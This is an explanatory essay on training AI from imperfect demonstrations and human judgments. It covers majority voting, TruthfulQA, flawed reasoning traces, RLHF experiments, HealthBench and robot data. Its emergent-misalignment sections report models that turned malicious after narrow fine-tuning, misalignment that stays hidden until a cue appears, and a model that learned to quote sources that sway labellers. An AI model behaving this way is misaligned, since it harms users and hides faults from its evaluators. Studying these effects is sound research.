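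The paper proves that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best demonstrator if all demonstrators contribute equally to every kind of situation. The clone's expected score is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. Sampling at a low temperature avoids this limit, even when no demonstrator is good at everything. Suppose one specialist always answers law questions correctly and guesses among four options on medical ones, while another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 62.5%. In the pooled data, the right answer to every question has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong answer 12.5%, so the most common answer is always right.

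Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### When most demonstrators are wrong

A model can learn the right answer even when most demonstrators are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by 100 such experts. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. If 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong ones, only about two experts give each wrong answer.

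People who don't know a subject often repeat the same misconception, and this kind of vote fails when they do. But training data doesn't necessarily give everyone an equal vote. If 30% of people know the truth about a topic and each writes three times as much about it as each of the other 70%, they supply 56% of the text, and the most common answer is right.

Abreu and colleagues tested this by varying how closely their simulated experts kept to subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A company that buys written demonstrations could aim for the same effect by sending each prompt to people who know the subject. If it sent every prompt to everyone instead, a misconception held by most people would appear in most of the demonstrations.

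A model can also combine what different demonstrators know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. For example, one expert might know who employs a person and another where that employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on single facts from different experts and on examples of how to combine two facts. It answered 34% of the questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60%.

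### Popular myths in web text

For many popular myths, the people who know better don't write enough to outweigh those who repeat the myth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting model errors *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that are likely given the model's training text. It poses 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror, that some people would answer incorrectly because of a misconception.

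TruthfulQA tested language models at a temperature of zero. The best, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked about a broken mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

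This result shows how the learner's errors differ from the demonstrators' errors. When GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, it had failed to learn multiplication from its data, and a larger model should do better. But the myth about mirrors is in the data, so a model that fits the data better is more likely to repeat it. On control questions with the same form but no misconception, larger models did do better.

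Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so the 58% does not measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use. The scores are also for models from 2021. Models released soon after the test, including one OpenAI trained with human feedback, did better but were still far behind the human. Researchers in 2026 still use the questions, mainly to check whether fine-tuning has made a model less truthful.

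### Wrong answers in worked solutions

Researchers have also deliberately put mistakes into demonstrations. Many of these experiments use *reasoning traces*, the long worked solutions that some language models write before answering. Stronger models wrote the traces in the studies below, so the results apply only indirectly to solutions written by people.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 mathematical traces and then on damaged versions of them. For one comparison, they used the same number of traces, all ending in a wrong answer. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

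| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps from other solutions in place of the original steps | 44.5% |

Training on demonstrations with wrong answers kept about two thirds of the improvement. Most of the remaining gap came from one test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the difference was three problems out of 30. Shuffling the steps in the demonstrations removed the whole improvement, even though each step was still sound. More than 92% of the resulting model's answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

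A larger replication, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. A small model attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Across several model families, models trained only on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of models trained only on the correct ones.

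Yu and colleagues also retested the trained models on the same problems. One model solved about 13% of them before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on right ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. They conclude that it had mainly learned how to work through a problem, by breaking it into parts and sustaining a long derivation. All the solutions shared this method, though their mistakes varied.

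If wrong answers do so little harm, removing them should bring little benefit. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers for each subject, applied different filters and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers each filter kept. With mathematics answers, the model's average score on tests in all subjects was 41.6 after training on a random half and 40.0 after training on answers that another language model had checked. Training on all the mathematics answers gave 41.9, though with twice as much data. In code and science, some filters did better than a random half, but none clearly beat keeping everything.

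The quality of demonstrations still matters. A bad method can produce a correct answer, and a filter that checks only the answer will accept the demonstration. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces written with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the answer led to traces that stated it early and then justified it. Training on them lowered the score on a standard mathematics test by 16.2 points. An instruction to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

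*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine. The share of a model's reasoning steps that were wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after training on reasoning traces, measured on 784 questions it answered correctly both before and after.

Shuffled steps and answers stated in advance both do harm because nearly every training example contains them, so the model can't average them out. The collapse in performance after all the digits were randomised fits this explanation too, because no correct arithmetic was left for the model to copy.

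### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Some bad examples also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

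Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

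They also mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was bad. These figures are not safe limits, because a pattern inside the model that they had linked to misalignment grew stronger at 5% bad data, when the tests still found nothing wrong.

Their explanation builds on that pattern. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by making such a character more prominent, because that makes all the bad examples more likely at once. The character then affects answers on other subjects too. Wang and colleagues identified directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. Strengthening one direction, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and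 weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose the model attributes each dataset to one of two authors: a helpful programmer who writes insecure code 5% of the time, or a malicious one who does so 50% of the time. It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful author. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so after four insecure examples malice is the more likely explanation. Each secure example multiplies those odds by about 0.53. In a large mixed dataset, malice is therefore more likely if more than about 22% of the examples are insecure. The threshold would be lower if bad examples were stronger evidence of a bad author.

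This account may also explain why wrong reasoning traces do so little harm. An honest solver often makes mistakes in algebra, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of bad intent. By contrast, Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write wrong answers, and training on the wrong answers to mathematical questions also led to broad misalignment. But the comparison is indirect, because the studies of reasoning traces measured accuracy, not malice.

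Ordinary human mistakes probably resemble failed attempts more than deliberate sabotage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Later work partly supports the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar internal features in four other models and searched a million web documents for text connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. But changing the pretraining text may not be enough to prevent the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models pretrained on four different data mixtures all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

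### Replications in 2026

The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two runs for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. The original study's best-known misalignment rate, 20%, came from eight questions the researchers selected after seeing results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

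Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In one run, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of its task performance in five of the seven affected runs. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length, which casts doubt on how easily developers can reverse the effect.

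It is hard to predict which examples will cause the most harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ between models. Researchers also still disagree about what causes the broad effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they have supported the competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, which makes the explanations hard to test against one another.

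### Diluting bad examples can hide their effect

Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide their effect without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When told to format its answers as a piece of Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the data was 20% insecure code, and 25% of the time when it was 90%. Some misalignment appeared with this instruction even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

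In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well on general questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

In both experiments, the model could distinguish the good examples from the bad ones by their context, so it could fit them separately instead of averaging them. The same could happen with human demonstrations. If a firm's night-shift drivers are careless and its day-shift drivers are careful, a car that can detect darkness may learn from them to drive carelessly at night, and daytime tests would not reveal this.

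Training on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models passed the standard tests but were still misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code.

### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer keeps the flawed examples but adds an instruction to produce the flaw, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the trained model answered in French without the instruction.

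They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one with insecure code. This greatly reduced the misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, probably because the instruction described general malice rather than that specific fault.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, that answer adds 4.6 to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability to 50%, the answer adds only 0.7, which leaves much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Instructions that did not describe the fault had little effect, which supports this explanation. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) found that the more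 strongly an instruction drew out the bad behaviour before training, the better the protection it tended to give.

One of the three datasets contained only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it also caused some misalignment. This complicates the idea that models respond to evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still treats these answers as evidence of bad intent. Another possibility is that any answer unlike a normal assistant's weakens the model's usual character.

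Inoculation does not erase what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment with the instruction "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to the original could trigger it even when they meant the opposite. The risk was lower, though not zero, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. In the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation also made two of six models more likely to comply when a user explicitly asked them to misbehave, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes.

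The driving firm could try something similar by labelling the 85% of recordings with rolling stops "this driver ignores stop signs" and leaving out the label when the car drives itself. If the method worked as it did with Spanish and French, the car would learn to stop from the other 15%. But someone would first have to recognise rolling stops as a mistake.

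## Whether people judge work better than they do it

Ranking, filtering and inoculation prompting all rely on someone recognising a mistake, sometimes one they would make themselves. Developers expect this to work because they believe judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, a co-author of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on human preferences, states this as a general principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works.

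### What the argument assumes

The argument for training on judgments has four premises:

1. People can recognise good work more reliably than they can produce it.
2. Judges do not share the mistakes that the developer wants to remove.
3. The policy sometimes produces something better than the demonstrations, so that judges have something better to choose.
4. A reward model can learn the judges' standard from an affordable number of verdicts.

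The first premise is hard to test because the two abilities have no common scale. There is no obvious way to compare picking the better of two essays 80% of the time with writing essays that earn a B. In a clean test, the same people would do a task and judge work on it, and the experimenter would score their work and their judgments against a standard independent of both. Each of the best-known experiments with language models fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

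Developers can also rely on a weaker version of the first premise because, as the best-of-n formula showed, a judge only has to do better than chance. If a cloned policy performs about as well as its demonstrators, even a mediocre judge can help it outperform them.

Judging is no easier than doing on two-choice questions, because picking the right answer from a pair is the same as answering the question. Someone who answers 70% of such questions correctly also judges 70% of the pairs correctly, but they can still improve a policy that is right 70% of the time. If they choose between two of the policy's answers and all the errors are independent, their choice acts as a third vote, and accuracy rises to 78%, the same as for a majority vote among three such people. On questions where a false belief leaves both the judge and the policy right only 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 22%. Judging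 can be easier than doing only when there are many possible outputs and the hard part is finding a good one.

The second premise is more plausible for some mistakes than for others. A person who cannot steer a robot arm smoothly can still see that it dropped the cup. But someone who believes a popular myth will probably repeat it when writing an answer and prefer it when judging one.

### When checking is as hard as doing

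The belief that checking work is easier than doing it comes partly from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems, no computer can quickly find a solution. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this is little evidence that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

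Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a single instruction is enough, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. In practice, too, writing secure software can be easier than establishing that a stranger's software is secure. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

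One reply is that a judge can send back work they cannot check. Someone who wants to write a program that stops can make this obvious or supply a proof. Another reply is that help with finding faults makes judging easier. Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

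Both replies have limits. Sending work back helps only if judges realise they cannot tell whether it is good. An author who wants approval more than quality can hide a fault in one place, while the judge has to search everywhere. Confirming faults one at a time also never shows that none remain.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that the underlying disagreement is about whether checking work is easy. The claim that checking is easy is stronger than the claim that it is easier than doing the work, because both can be hard. A buyer may miss serious faults in a refrigerator and still be far better at choosing one than at building one.

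The two sides also often mean different kinds of judgment. Training on comparisons only requires a judge to say which of two clips shows better driving, and a passenger can easily see which car stopped at the stop sign. An inspector deciding whether to allow the car on the road has to judge whether it will ever do something dangerous, and clips from dry roads cannot show what it will do in snow.

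### The generation–verification gap

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply a related idea to the fourth premise. They say a task has a *generation–verification gap* if the rule for recognising good outputs is simpler than the rule for producing them. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction.

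Swamy and colleagues wanted to explain why training a reward model helps at all. A reward model learns from human comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about human preferences than those comparisons do, even when it scores new outputs. Direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, should therefore do at least as well. They prove that the two approaches give the same policy under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and equally flexible sets of functions for policies and reward models. In practice, however, training with a reward model usually works better.

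To find out why, they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using a direct and a two-stage approach, with the same human comparisons, fine-tuned starting model and optimisation method for both. In the direct approach, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the two-stage approach, a reward model learned from them first. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the summaries from the two-stage approach to be better. Without any new human data, the two-stage approach also improved a policy that had already been through direct training.

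Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the training set by scoring the policy's summaries of additional posts made almost no difference, which suggests that the policy did not benefit simply from seeing more examples. The two-stage approach also still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, which is evidence against the explanation that reward models make better use of varied data.

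Their own explanation relies on the gap. With limited data, a neural network can learn a simple rule more accurately than a complicated one. The first stage finds a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries. The second stage then searches only among policies that do well under such a rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

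If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when producing an output is no harder than recognising a good one. The researchers tested this first by limiting summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. The two-stage approach then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that roughly counts how many words of a person's reference summary appear in the same order in the model's. Applying the formula requires the reference summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it. With this judge, the two-stage approach gave no improvement.

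The prediction that the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons has not been confirmed. It stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers increased the amount of data. They think summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. They also point out that people with different views can produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No Bradley–Terry reward model can represent these.

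These experiments show that a neural network can learn some standards of judgment more easily than it can learn to meet them, but they don't show that those standards are good. A reward model would quickly learn "longer answers are better" from judges who believed it, because the rule is very simple.

### Early experiments with language models

The first strong evidence that human judgments could train a language model to outperform its demonstrations came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, then applied RLHF with 64,832 human comparisons.

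Paid labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a cloned model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the authors', which may have helped, but labellers still preferred them about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. Differences in length explained about a third of this model's advantage over a cloned model of the same size.

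Removing random errors does not seem to explain the result. The researchers ran all the models at a temperature of zero, and the cloned models' summaries were still worse than the human-written ones on Reddit. On a dataset of news articles, by contrast, a cloned model run at a low temperature had already surpassed the human-written summaries. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its official summary. Beating such weak demonstrations shows little about the value of human judgment, which was the main reason the team chose Reddit instead.

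However, the writers and judges in the Reddit experiment were different people. Ordinary users wrote the summaries as they finished a post, while the labellers who judged them had detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for asking the researchers questions. An earlier project had shown why labellers needed this guidance. Its labellers rewarded a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted, and its model produced summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers did not.

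Even well-trained judges often disagreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. If every pair had one better summary and judges made independent errors, 73% agreement would mean that each judge was right about 84% of the time. If the judges shared some errors, they could be less accurate and still agree as often.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked outputs and carried out the main evaluations. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts and the rankings about 33,000. Contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each ranking prompt, which yields six to 36 comparisons. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started as versions of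 GPT-3.

The contractors liked the original GPT-3's outputs least. They liked GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt better, the model cloned from demonstrations better still, and the model trained on rankings best. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

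The comparison between cloning and rankings was unequal because the model trained on rankings had also learned from the demonstrations, so it had more human data and more training. Human judgments also helped the cloned model somewhat, because the researchers used the reward model to choose its final version. The model trained on rankings may also have learned the tastes of the contractors who then evaluated it. To check, the researchers recruited contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The main evaluation compared models with one another, so it shows that adding rankings worked better than cloning alone, but not that the resulting model surpassed the people who wrote the demonstrations.

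Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made that comparison directly in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through a text-only browser and quoting sources. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, without which the model could not have used the browser's commands. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers. The best system applied best-of-64 sampling to the cloned model.

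| Best-of-64 answers compared with | How often judges preferred best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| Answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
| The highest-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |
| Answers by the cloned model | 68% |

Of these comparisons, the first is the most informative about human judgment, because the demonstrators and the judges followed very similar instructions. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, since a model trained only by imitation would not normally beat its demonstrators. They add that such a model might still be preferred more than 50% of the time if it were less noisy than they are.

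The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of whether the clone surpassed the demonstrators. A 56% preference over the demonstrators corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24 units, and a 68% preference over the clone to a lead of 0.75. If preferences add up consistently, which they may not, the clone would be about 0.51 units behind the demonstrators, and judges would prefer its answers to theirs about 37% of the time. In that case, reducing noise was not enough for the clone to surpass them.

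Reinforcement learning improved the clone less than best-of-64 did. Judges preferred the resulting model to the clone 58% of the time. The difference had been much larger before the researchers tuned the clone's training time and temperature, so comparisons with a poorly tuned clone can exaggerate the value of judges.

Nakano and colleagues also measured the effect of adding demonstrations. Each doubling raised the clone's reward-model score by about 0.13 units, enough for judges to prefer the new clone about 53% of the time. If that trend continued, matching best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. That is far more than the 21,500 comparisons, although best-of-64 also requires the model to answer every question 64 times. The demonstrators submitted only one answer per question, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done if they had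 written several and picked the best.

Labellers could judge the answers partly because the researchers had changed the task to checking whether a quoted source supports a claim. Labellers agree more often on this, and it is much easier than checking an arbitrary factual claim, which often takes expertise even with a search engine. But the labellers still found it hard to spot subtle fabrications, and a model can learn to quote whatever sources they find convincing.

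### Doctors as writers and judges

The question is harder for later models, which often write better answers than the people who judge them. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek urgent care. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against these criteria.

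OpenAI also had doctors write answers, either from scratch or by editing answers from its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024. Doctors who wrote without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, according to the health technology site DHInsights, doctors' answers were no longer significantly better than those of the newer models.

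Editing requires both judging and doing, because an editor has to notice a fault and then fix it. The doctors may have stopped improving the answers because little was wrong with them, or because they could no longer see what was wrong. The scores are some evidence for the second explanation. Judged against criteria that doctors had written in advance, the best model, o3, scored 0.60, well short of full marks, so its answers still had many shortcomings. Doctors may be better at listing what a good answer needs than at noticing when a fluent answer leaves some of it out.

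Clinical trials give mixed evidence. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them by 16%. If good work were easy to recognise, one would expect the doctors to have benefited from the model. In a second trial, on complex heart conditions, three specialists compared assessments without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. They preferred the assisted assessments 46.7% of the time and those by cardiologists alone 32.7% of the time.

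HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests work that clinicians do, including consultations, documentation and medical research. Doctors wrote answers for comparison with unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Author of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
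| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones. This selection probably worked against the models, though other features of the test may have favoured them.

One concern is that the grader is a language model. *HealthBench* compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of doctors and found about as much agreement as between two doctors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 graded answers and found a macro-F1 score of 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to criteria an answer met and criteria it failed, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with doctors roughly as well as they agree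 with one another, but that agreement is limited. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in the doctors' disagreements was not explained by who was grading or which criterion they applied. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the analysis could not separate lasting differences of opinion from a doctor's own inconsistency.

The criteria also have faults. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) argues that a criterion written by a doctor may be clinically correct without being a valid measurement. Its main automated check flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional for bundling several requirements, and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. Bundling can change the scores. If a ten-point criterion requires two pieces of advice, an answer with only one gets no points, but it would get five if each piece had its own five-point criterion.

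Doctors don't usually write long chat messages to patients, as OpenAI acknowledges. A doctor who would ask a patient three quick questions in person may leave out things that the criteria reward. Developers have also had years of feedback from doctors on what a good chatbot answer contains, while the doctors who wrote the comparison answers may have had little practice writing one. The doctors' low scores may therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar format.

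The published results are also hard to check. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, notes that OpenAI published neither the individual answers nor confidence intervals. It questions the benchmark's correction for length, which affected models differently. It recommends using several graders and having clinicians check a sample.

A later comparison removes the concern about the automatic grader. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of doctors wrote answers, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of doctors compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models on every criterion, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.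 OpenAI was again evaluating its own product, and the answers were still chat messages.

This comes close to testing the first premise directly, since members of one profession preferred answers that their colleagues had not managed to write. It cannot test the second premise. If most doctors hold the same outdated belief about a treatment, the doctors who write answers will repeat it and the panel will approve. Exposing that mistake would require evidence beyond the profession's current opinion, such as the outcomes of patients who followed the advice.

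### From writing answers to judging them

Developers moved people from writing answers to judging them before these questions were settled. In *Llama 2*, Meta's team reports being surprised that, after fine-tuning on answers written by annotators, the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. More handwritten answers would have added little, so the team put more of the annotation effort into comparing answers.

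OpenAI's work with doctors follows the same pattern on a larger scale. By June 2026, doctors had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and OpenAI turned their feedback into grading criteria. The doctors also describe what an ideal response would do, which is somewhere between judging and demonstrating. Unlike a written answer, which shows one way to handle one conversation, a well-chosen criterion can apply to thousands of answers.

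In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge the work. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a method called ReST-EM, in which a language model writes many solutions to each problem, an automatic check discards those that fail, and the model trains on the rest. The cycle can then repeat. On mathematics and coding problems, this worked better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions alone. A model can supply several correct solutions to a problem for which people have written only one. People must still supply the problems and design or train a reward function. Too many rounds can also make the model overfit to a small set of problems.

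The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero, a model it trained to reason without any supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came entirely from rules. One rule checked the answer by matching it to a known answer or running the code, and another checked the format. The model became good at reasoning without being shown a worked solution during this training.

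But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because a rule that checks only the final answer penalises neither. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company addressed this in its next model, R1. The company first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. The model then generated new solutions, and the company fine-tuned on the best of these and on examples of writing and other tasks, about 800,000 examples in all. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general requests and used reward models trained on preferences, because no simple rule can check whether an answer is helpful.

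Examples therefore remained useful even where automatic checks worked well, because they set a style that the checks did not measure and covered tasks that the checks could not grade.

In 2026, people's own work also serves as a benchmark for models, as when doctors write answers to compare with a model's. Human demonstrations remain most important in robotics. A pretrained language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing and can usually produce a reasonable first attempt for someone to judge. A robot arm has no comparable experience, and its early attempts may achieve nothing or break something. Developers therefore still record people doing the task, and have to decide what to do with recordings of people doing it badly.

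## Removing or down-weighting flawed robot demonstrations

A developer with a few hundred robot demonstrations, some of them clumsy, can train on them all, delete the worst, or give some less weight in the loss. Deletion helps if the flawed demonstrations mainly teach mistakes, but hurts if they also contain something the good ones lack, such as how to pick up an object after dropping it. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes on the same task.

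### Sorting demonstrators by skill

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated robot arms remotely and record each task 50 times. They classed two operators as better, two as okay and two as worse based on experience, whereas ILEED estimates skill from the recordings. Another set contains 200 recordings of each task, all by one experienced operator. Researchers still use the resulting benchmark, *robomimic*.

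The table gives success rates on Square, a task in which the arm places a square nut on a rod. One cloned policy used only the current observation, while the other also used a memory of earlier ones.

| Source of recordings | Number | Policy without memory | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
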